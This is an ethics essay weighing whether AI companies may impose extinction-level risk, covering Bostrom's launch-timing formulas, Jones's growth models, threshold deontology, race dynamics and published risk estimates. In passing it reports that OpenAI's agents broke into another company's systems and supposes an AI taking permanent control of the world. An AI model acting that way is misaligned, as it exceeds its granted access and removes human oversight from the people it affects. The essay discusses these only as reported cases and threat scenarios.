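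## Could the benefits of advanced AI reach a threshold?

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths, a company would have a much stronger case for taking risks than if it were only protecting its investors from losses, because it would be trying to avert the kind of disaster that Moore counted towards a threshold.

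Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped draw attention to the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes this case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and thinks comparisons with Russian roulette are mistaken.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate that low, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it now, instead of never, increases life expectancy if:

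(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom recognises that people care about more than life expectancy. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore also tries a formula in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, with the rate of decline set to a typical value from health economics. This change alone would lower the 97% only to about 93%, because the possible gain is so large. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and denies that his results by themselves support any particular policy.

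### Growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones reaches much more cautious results when the benefit is money. He supposes that AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but that using it carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. How much risk is worth taking depends on γ, a number that represents how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income improves people's lives by the same amount, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth cannot improve their lives beyond a certain ceiling.

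| γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The percentages are the highest extinction risks that are acceptable under Jones's calculation. In the last column, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. This makes a large difference because longer lives and extinction are, as he puts it, "in the same units". People who are comfortable gain little from more money but a lot from living longer.

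In a simpler version, the risk builds up for as long as society uses the AI. With γ at 1 and a 1% risk each year, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best choice is not to use it at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the result mainly shows how much the best choice depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

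### What a constraint adds

These calculations are consequentialist because they compare average results regardless of who causes the deaths. A person who dies of cancer because a company held back counts the same as a person whom the company's AI kills.

A threshold deontologist would give the deaths the company causes extra weight. In Bostrom's example, success gives each person 1,360 more years and failure takes away 40. Under the multiplicative rule, launching is permissible only if:

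(1 − x) × 1,360 > m × x × 40

| What success gives each person | Highest risk if m is 1 | Highest risk if m is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,360 extra years | 97% | 3.3% |
| 20 extra years | 33% | 0.05% |
| One death averted, however many years it adds | 50% | 0.1% |

So the benefits of advanced AI could reach even a demanding threshold if the risk was low enough. But when m is 1,000, the limit is over 60 times higher if all 1,360 years count than if only 20 do.

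Curing dementia or heart disease clearly averts a harm by Keating's standard. It is less clear that someone who dies at 600 instead of 1,400 has suffered a comparable harm. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. He rejects this view because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. Even now, most very old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

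This is a good argument for counting deaths at 90 as serious losses, but it doesn't show that missing a tenth century of life is as bad as losing decades a person was already going to have. A child killed by an AI system would lose those decades because of what somebody did. It seems reasonable to give the later centuries some weight, but much less than we give to extra years that would spare people an early or painful death.

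### Launching later

The company should compare launching now with less harmful alternatives, such as waiting, as well as with never launching. If safety research makes the system less dangerous each year, people who survive the delay will get the same cures at lower risk.

Bostrom works out how long to wait if the aim is only to maximise life expectancy. Let d₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, d₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. His formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

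(d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + r)

He sets d₀ at 1/40 and d₁ at 1/1,400. The table applies his formula to four rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If research makes little progress, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime. If it progresses very fast, a short wait is enough.

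The formula overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year, but the real figure is 62 million, or about 0.8%. At the real rate, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula implies launching when the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. If the risk started at 20%, that would mean waiting for years instead of months. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the error is smaller for long delays.

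A constraint strengthens the case for waiting. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, would die during a year's delay, so a consequentialist who counted lives would accept the delay if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Under a constraint with m at 1,000, the company should accept the delay even if it cut the risk by only one in 130,000. The deaths during the delay would be terrible, but the company would not be killing those people.

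Bostrom himself favours a well-timed pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research will progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so developers should reach that point quickly and then wait months, or perhaps a few years, before launching. A company with a lead over its rivals could do this without any new law, although he thinks such leads are now only a few months long. He also warns that a broader pause could go wrong, for example by pushing the work into secret or military projects or by becoming a permanent ban. These are serious objections to a badly designed pause, but they don't show that a company has to launch as soon as it can.

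The danger may also be unnecessary if a less capable AI, built only for medical research, could find the cures. Bostrom doubts that systems short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials. But he accepts that such a breakthrough would make long delays much less deadly. If people knew that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer superintelligence and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at today's rates. A company that says it has to endanger everyone to cure ageing should be able to explain why it can't do so with a safer medical AI.

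### People in suitcases

Leona's sixth patient gains nothing from the operation, whereas the people an AI company endangers might all live longer if the company succeeds. If the company's gamble is in everyone's interest, perhaps no constraint applies and the company has no threshold to meet.

In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) tests this idea with three people, A, B and C, each trapped in a suitcase. A runaway trolley is about to hit two of the suitcases. The third is on a footbridge, and toppling it onto the track would stop the trolley but kill whoever is inside. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase. If a bystander does nothing, each person has a two in three chance of dying. Toppling the suitcase reduces that to one in three, so all three seem to have reason to want it toppled.

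Now suppose everyone knows that A is on the footbridge. Toppling the suitcase is no longer in A's interest, and most deontologists would forbid it. Kowalczyk uses "ex-ante deontology" for the view that the bystander should topple the suitcase only when nobody knows who is inside. Nozick's reason for constraints seems to support this view. He thought they protect a person who "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", but in the first case each person gets a better chance of living.

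Kowalczyk argues that ex-ante deontology gives bad results when people learn more over time. In one case, the bystander has to push a rusty lever for more than an hour and will find out partway through who is on the footbridge. On this view, the bystander should start pushing and then stop. The two people on the track die anyway, and the person on the footbridge is left mildly traumatised for nothing. In another case, the bystander can act at noon or wait until one o'clock, when everyone will know who is where. Waiting would spare the survivors an hour of listening to someone scream. But a bystander who expects to refuse once they know who is where will act at noon instead.

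Refusing to topple the suitcase in either case has its own problem. Kowalczyk imagines buttons that each move one person to the same position around a second track, where the suitcase on the footbridge will fall and stop a second trolley. Each button halves one person's risk and affects nobody else, so it seems right to press it. But pressing all three has the same result as toppling the original suitcase. Someone who approves of pressing each button but not of toppling the suitcase must think that pressing one is better than pressing none, two better than one, three better than two, and none better than three. Kowalczyk concludes that deontology "does not take individual people seriously" and suggests giving up constraints.

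A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a post about the paper, objects that toppling the suitcase is not good for everyone, since it is bad for whoever is on the footbridge. This is true if we identify people by where they are, but the bystander can't act on it for any particular person's sake. The original post gives a medical case that makes the objection harder to accept. Ten people are in a coma, and nine of them have a fatal disease. A medicine would cure the nine but kill the healthy one, and the doctor can't tell them apart. It would be strange to let nine people die when the medicine gives each of the ten a much better chance of surviving.

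Another reply, from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, is that the bystander may either topple the suitcase or refuse, because it is hard to weigh people's survival against their autonomy. Kowalczyk answers that the case would seem no different if the suitcases contained children too young to have any autonomy. That is a good answer for the suitcase case, but most of the people an AI company would endanger are conscious adults, and if the patients in the coma case could speak, the doctor would certainly have to ask for their consent.

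In one way, AI fits the argument better than the suitcases do. If the worst outcome is extinction, everyone dies or everyone survives, so the company is not sacrificing one person to save two others, and nobody will later turn out to have been the one on the footbridge.

However, the launch has to be better for everyone than waiting, not just better than never launching. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Launching today might be the only hope for an 80-year-old with cancer, while a healthy child would be better off waiting twenty years for a safer system. Since launching today would be against the child's interest, Nozick's reason for the constraint still applies to the child.

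Some people would also refuse the gamble even if it lengthened their lives on average. Jones expects rich people and people who dislike risk to be less willing to take it. An old person might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake. Kowalczyk discusses a Jehovah's Witness whose life a doctor could save with an unwanted blood transfusion. He regards the loss of autonomy as a harm, and if that harm is great enough, the transfusion is not in the patient's interest. By that standard, forcing the AI gamble on people who object may not be in their interest either. Unlike a surgeon, who can operate on only the patients who agree, a company can't launch superintelligence for only the people who want it.

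The prospect of sharing the benefits still makes endangering the public a less serious wrong than killing someone who has nothing to gain, and on a sliding scale that should lower the threshold.

### The far future

A company might also claim to act for people who don't exist yet. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that what matters most about people's actions today is their effect on the far future. An earlier version of their argument relied on what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle, which holds that when enough value is at stake, constraints tend to be insignificant in comparison, so people ought to do whatever is best. This is close to a simple threshold, and the value at stake in the future could be large enough to pass almost any threshold.

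The later, more careful version applies only when "there are no serious side-constraints", and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives examples such as donating to prevent pandemics. Exposing everyone alive to a risk of death infringes a very serious constraint, so a company could not rely on this version. In support of the principle, *In defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that moderate deontologists already let high stakes override even the most serious constraints. But these deontologists don't have to agree that every kind of benefit can be added up to reach those stakes.

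Mogensen rejects the Stakes Principle. He also appeals to the non-identity problem, which arises because decisions made today affect who will be born. If a company holds back, the people who live in the year 3000 will mostly be different people from those who would have lived if it had gone ahead, so they can't complain that the company made them worse off.

Other critics object to adding up tiny claims. Suppose a launch would give each of ten quadrillion future people an extra one in a billion chance of escaping an early death. That would save ten million lives on average, but each person's claim is tiny compared with that of someone alive today who faces a 1% risk of being killed. Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) that sceptics of adding up small claims therefore have reason to resist longtermism. Karri Heikkinen finds the same conflict, traces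 it to the Stakes Principle, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against limits on aggregation than to try to accommodate them. Tenenbaum's example of the virus and the running shoes gives that argument some good support.

The company has a bigger problem even if all future lives count in full, because extinction would prevent those lives. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself without superintelligence, and a successful launch would remove that danger completely. Launching would then improve humanity's chance of survival only if the launch carried a risk of extinction below 10%. If waiting made the launch safer, those future lives would be a reason to wait. If there would be an estimated ten quadrillion future people, a year's delay would be worth its 62 million deaths if it reduced the risk of extinction by just one in 160 million.

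Jones finds an exception when he gives the future more weight and AI halves the death rate as well as making people richer. The acceptable risk then rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer. If AI only makes people richer, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, for example from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2 and infinite income. The higher figure depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could get the same medicine a few decades later, nearly all of those later generations would benefit from it anyway.

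### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses an analogy much less favourable to the companies. A family is in a taxi when a canal bridge begins to open in front of them, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the paper. He notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe from AI, far more is at stake on both sides, and the driver at least asks the passengers. He thinks all three give Altman even more reason for restraint. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't vindicate the decision, just as a successful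 jump would not have vindicated the driver.

Häggström judges that the current risks are in double digits and that the companies have not shown otherwise, so he concludes that what they are doing is impermissible. He asks for democratic consent from voters who understand the danger, not for each person's consent. In *Full speed ahead*, a later response to Bostrom's paper, he called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

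The taxi is a poor comparison for superintelligence that would cure ageing, since five minutes is a trivial gain. It is a fairer comparison for most actual releases. A new model might help with medical research, but it won't give anyone another 1,360 years of life, and a company can't count the whole benefit of superintelligence in favour of every model it releases on the way there.

To make the analogy fair to Bostrom, suppose that a passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. Jumping the gap might now be justified if the patient would otherwise die and everyone else in the car agreed. But if the bridge will close in five minutes and the patient can probably survive until then, the driver should wait. And if there are children in the back, the driver should not jump just to improve their own chances of reaching old age by having a hospital nearby.

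## Does it count that someone else would build it anyway?

If the taxi driver in Häggström's example refuses to jump the canal, nobody jumps it. AI companies often say their situation is different because a less careful company will build the same systems if a careful one stops. A company that believes this can count a catastrophe caused by the rival among the harms it prevents by continuing.

### What the companies have said

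The companies that use this argument most are OpenAI and Anthropic, and it predates both. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". But OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls its decision to develop AI "a calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

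Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic likewise wrote in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Some American officials agree, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

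Amodei gave a different version in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He thinks Anthropic lowers the overall risk by setting an example that competitors have to follow, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For instance, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

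On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. They add that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

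Taken literally, OpenAI's promise applies even if someone else would build the technology anyway. If a rival were about to surrender human control, one might argue for building first at a slightly lower risk, but the promise would forbid it.

### Carlsmith's post

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the guidelines for Claude's character and behaviour, after studying AI risk for about seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he is unusually harsh about the industry he was joining.

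He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Ideally no single government would be either, though he is less sure that this is achievable. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knows of, which he spent much of the previous year writing up, is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time.

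Carlsmith also denies that cures and economic growth justify the present risk, since even someone who cared only about their own life would probably do better to wait a few years while safety research improved. He concludes that "the only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He warns that this argument has bad versions too, such as that others will build it anyway and one would like to be involved.

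He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to do this. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own while others continue. It may one day have to drop out of the race and turn to advocacy and published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

He joined partly because Anthropic can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger, and push for good industry standards and regulation. He tentatively thinks these benefits outweigh its contribution to the race, and he feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison would have to include what its staff would be doing instead. He also thought he was well suited to the job and would learn a lot from it. Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, he would not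 consider that a decisive reason against working there, because one person's work can still help.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Carlsmith's post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and thought he had ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty that would restrain every company. The second criticism is not quite fair, because Carlsmith supports such restraint and argues that people inside a company can promote it. He also argues that a pause would only buy time, so someone has to learn how to make AI safe. But he declines to explain how he compared the job with others he could have done, so readers can't judge whether treaty work would have been better.

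On the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, another reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it would be safe. Carlsmith answered that he was unsure how much public support to require for a technology that was otherwise safe. He said he might still sign and that he supported the right kind of global ban.

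Carlsmith's post defends taking a job at Anthropic better than it defends Anthropic itself. A doctor who joins an army to treat the wounded may do nothing wrong, even if the generals are fighting an unjust war. Similarly, Anthropic could be wrong to build its models while Carlsmith was right to try to make them less dangerous. He considers whether deontology permits working for an organisation that does more harm than good, but he mostly relies on an intuition that some safety researchers he knows are right to do so, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic.

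The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger. According to Curi and colleagues, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

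### Halving the risk

Suppose a rival is going to build a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone. Your company can take the rival's place completely and build a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone instead. With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 2.4 billion for the rival's system and 1.2 billion for yours.

A consequentialist would tell you to build, but the multiplicative rule forbids it for any m of 2 or more, because the harm averted is exactly twice the harm done. If m is 1,000, your system's risk would have to be below 0.03% for the rule to permit building. The additive rule would permit you to build, as it usually does with numbers this large.

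Amodei would object to treating the 15% as given. He thinks AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully people build it, and that the right choices can make the risk "very small". If that meant 0.02%, the company would avert 1,500 times the harm it did and could meet even a threshold of 1,000. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this on the grounds that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary too. If Lifland is right, or if Carlsmith's estimate is anywhere near correct, the risk from a company that builds now is much closer to 15% than to 0.02%.

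### When the rival builds too

The example assumed that the rival disappears. More often, a new company adds a competitor, and the public faces both risks. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system kills everyone is 1 − (0.70 × 0.85), or 40.5%.

| What happens | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The rival builds alone | 30% |
| Your company replaces the rival | 15% |
| Both build | 40.5% |
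| Both build, and the rival hurries, so its own risk rises to 35% | 44.8% |
| Both build, and the rival copies your methods, so its own risk falls to 15% | 27.8% |

Even a consequentialist would now tell you to stay out unless you had a good chance of replacing the rival or changing how it behaves. If you would either replace the rival or build alongside it, the chance of replacing it would have to be more than 41%. If the rival were certain to keep building, your example would have to cut its risk from 30% to below about 17.6%.

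Assuming that the two companies' failures are independent exaggerates the harm of entering. If both relied on the same flawed methods, your system might fail only where the rival's would have failed anyway, and the total risk would stay at 30%. A careful company's AI might also help to defend people against a careless company's. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary on an essay of the same name by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the main remaining argument for making models more capable is that scaled-up AI is needed to defend computer systems against other scaled-up AI. That would be a benefit, but the company would have to show that its defences prevented more harm than its own models threatened. OpenAI's case is weakened by the fact that its agents broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026.

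Since Anthropic says it is not trying to get there first, its argument depends mainly on influencing competitors. As evidence, Amodei says that competitors take an interest in a safety practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. This may well be true, but he doesn't estimate how much it has reduced the risk any competitor poses. In the example, the rival's risk has to fall by about two-fifths to offset the risk the new company adds.

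A company's influence on its competitors can also be harmful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence induces other companies to race, and that the safety standard it sets is far too low to make up for this. Amodei himself accepts that leading the field accelerates it, and that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company in second place. A company that wanted only to set an example would therefore have a reason to stay slightly behind. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, which would mean that each additional competitor makes the others more dangerous.

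### Doing wrong to prevent a worse wrong

Most deontologists think a passer-by may not kill one person to stop a gunman from killing a dozen. By that standard, a company may not endanger the public just because a rival would endanger it more.

But the passer-by's victim was otherwise safe, whereas the company and its rival threaten the same people. Suppose someone is about to play Russian roulette on the sleeping stranger with two bullets in a six-chamber revolver. A second gambler offers to fire instead, with one bullet, and the first agrees to go home. The sleeper's chance of death falls from one in three to one in six. A multiplicative threshold of 2 would forbid the second gambler to fire, which seems too strict if there is no other way to protect the sleeper. The constraint exists for the sleeper's sake, and the sleeper would presumably prefer the lower risk.

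In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Williams describes two people in similar positions. Jim, a traveller, comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty prisoners shot. The captain will release nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, though he didn't think this was obvious, and he doubted that George had to take the job.

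An AI company is more like George than Jim. Jim can see the firing squad, and the prisoners are begging him to accept. The company has only a prediction about what a rival will do over several years, during which the rival could fail, change its mind or come under new laws. The public also hasn't asked the company to take the rival's place.

The case for the second gambler also holds only if the first one goes home. If both fire, the sleeper's chance of death rises to 44%. Likewise, a company that adds to the danger can't claim to be acting for the sake of the people it endangers, so the usual constraint applies in full.

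### Is building the last resort?

The second gambler has to explain why they don't take the gun away or wake the sleeper. Similarly, a company has to show that nothing safer would deal with the rival. It could campaign for a treaty, publish evidence of danger, or do safety research on less capable models. It could also help a more careful competitor, as OpenAI promised in its charter.

To count as a last resort, an action must follow serious attempts at the alternatives, though hopeless ones need not be tried. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this proposal, development should resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei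 also wants coordination with China, but he would keep building in the meantime.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gives the best reason not to stop first. In an interview that a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post, he says he would want no part in a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. If Anthropic announced that it was stopping, governments and other companies might act in response, or they might laugh and carry on. Karnofsky calls this an inherently difficult political judgement, which is fair. But uncertainty about whether a pause would work is a reason to find out, perhaps by asking competitors and governments in advance what they would do, rather than proof that building is the only option left.

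A company can also slow down somewhat on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes a passage announcing that Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic gave up this time voluntarily, which weakens any claim that competition leaves a company no choice. But six weeks is very short compared with the years Lifland thinks are necessary.

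What a company says in public has to match what it asks for in private. In a post that Curi and colleagues quote, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". A company that worked against binding rules could not also use the lack of rules as its excuse for building.

A justification that depends on what a rival is doing should also end when the rival stops. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. He left when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, though nearly all his colleagues stayed.

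### If every company reasons this way

Any number of companies can believe they are the most careful, though only one can be right. Suppose five companies each put their own risk at 15% and every rival's at 30%, while the true figure for all five is 20%. Each one builds because it expects to halve the risk. If all five systems go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 67%.

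People who want to build something are poor judges of whether they would build it more safely than others. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. A company should therefore discount its own estimate that it would be safer than others, or at least ask outsiders to check it.

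Carlsmith considers whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all do worse if they all race than if they all hold back. If so, someone might argue that Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants every company to follow. He replies that some competitors plan to "charge ahead" whatever the others do. Anthropic's restraint would not influence them, so it can't treat its own decision as a decision for everyone.

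This reply works when competitors really would continue regardless, but not when the companies would all rather stop together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. If OpenAI continues only because Anthropic does, and Anthropic only because OpenAI does, neither can use the other to justify the danger.

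China is the harder case, since American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would let American companies pause together for some months, perhaps longer if Chinese developers have been learning from American releases. But a Chinese company could make Bessent's argument about the United States, and both countries would then be endangering everyone because of what each expected the other to do.

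A company that sincerely relies on this argument could promise to stop if its main rivals also stopped, on terms that outsiders could verify. It would lose nothing by promising if the rivals refused. OpenAI's statement of 30 November comes close to such a promise, but Constantin points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. That is a reason to ask for the support, and in the meantime each company can publish the terms on which it would stop.

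## Where would a threshold for catastrophic AI risk sit?

A company that publishes the conditions under which it would stop has to specify how much risk is too much. The multiplicative rule gives a way to calculate a limit, but nobody knows the right numbers to put into it, so the results below are illustrations, not safety standards.

### A ceiling on the risk

Suppose N people are alive and launching an AI system has a chance p of killing them all. If the launch succeeds, it saves a share q of them from an otherwise certain death. On average, the launch kills p × N people and saves (1 − p) × q × N, so the multiplicative rule permits it only if:

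(1 − p) × q × N > m × p × N

N cancels out, and rearranging gives a ceiling on the risk:

p < q / (m + q)

| Share of people saved (q) | Ceiling if m is 1 | If m is 10 | If m is 100 | If m is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| One in ten | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One in a hundred | 0.99% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

With m at 10, a company that would save everyone may run a risk of about 9%, and one that would save a tenth of people may run a risk of about 1%. With m at 1,000, even a company that would save everyone may run a risk of only 0.1%. The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the benefit, q, to the strictness of the constraint, m, so making the benefit ten times smaller has the same effect as making the constraint ten times stricter.

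The top row strongly favors the company because it assumes that without this launch nobody alive would ever get the cures, and that everyone would die of something the AI could have prevented. If the same cures would arrive safely a year later, launching now would save only the 0.8% of people who would die in the meantime. With m at 10, the company could then add a risk of at most about one in 1,300 by launching early.

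An additive threshold makes almost no difference at this scale, so whether the threshold is additive or multiplicative matters far more than the value of T. With no threshold and q at 1, the ceiling is 50%. Setting T at 1,000 lives lowers it by about three millionths of a percentage point. To bring it down to 9%, T would have to be 72 billion lives, nine times the number of people alive. Someone with an additive threshold could therefore forbid killing one person to save 900 and still permit a 49% chance of killing everyone.

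### What the ceiling leaves out

The formula counts only people who are alive now. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that ten quadrillion people could still live on Earth, so a one in a million risk of extinction would mean ten billion lives lost on average. If preventing those lives counted as killing, the 9% ceiling would fall to about one in 12.5 million. A deontologist has a good reason not to count them this way, since nobody kills a person who never exists. Häggström has come to see future generations as an impractical detour in arguments about AI, because the danger to people already alive is enough. But most people would think extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, and the formula treats them as equal.

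The formula also leaves out harms short of death. If an AI system took permanent control of the world and kept everyone alive, the formula would show no harm. It also leaves out benefits other than saving lives, such as an end to chronic pain, and some of them should count.

The ceiling is higher for smaller disasters. If failure would kill a share s of people, the ceiling becomes q / (m × s + q). With m at 10 and q at 0.1, the ceiling for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is about 9%, compared with 1% for extinction. Comparing an estimate of AI risk with a ceiling therefore makes sense only if both are for the same disaster.

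### How high is the risk?

Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade drew the most attention in 2026. It concerns systems that nobody has built yet. He considers the danger from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), his colleague Samuel Marks says that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior staff at AI companies are generally more worried than junior ones.

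Amodei gives similar figures for a different event. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he put the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. A collapse that most people survived would fit that description. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is even vaguer.

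Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Marketing might explain a chief executive's estimate, but not why so many other researchers are worried. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

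One of their questions asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up. With m at 10 and everyone saved, the gamble would be permissible at a 5% risk but not at 16.2%.

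Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took part, so alarmed people may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good evidence against this. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before also gave a median of 5%. It is harder to know whether someone who writes "5%" means that probability or just "unlikely". Someone who just means "unlikely" might as easily have written 0.05%, which would put the risk below a ceiling of 0.1% instead of above it.

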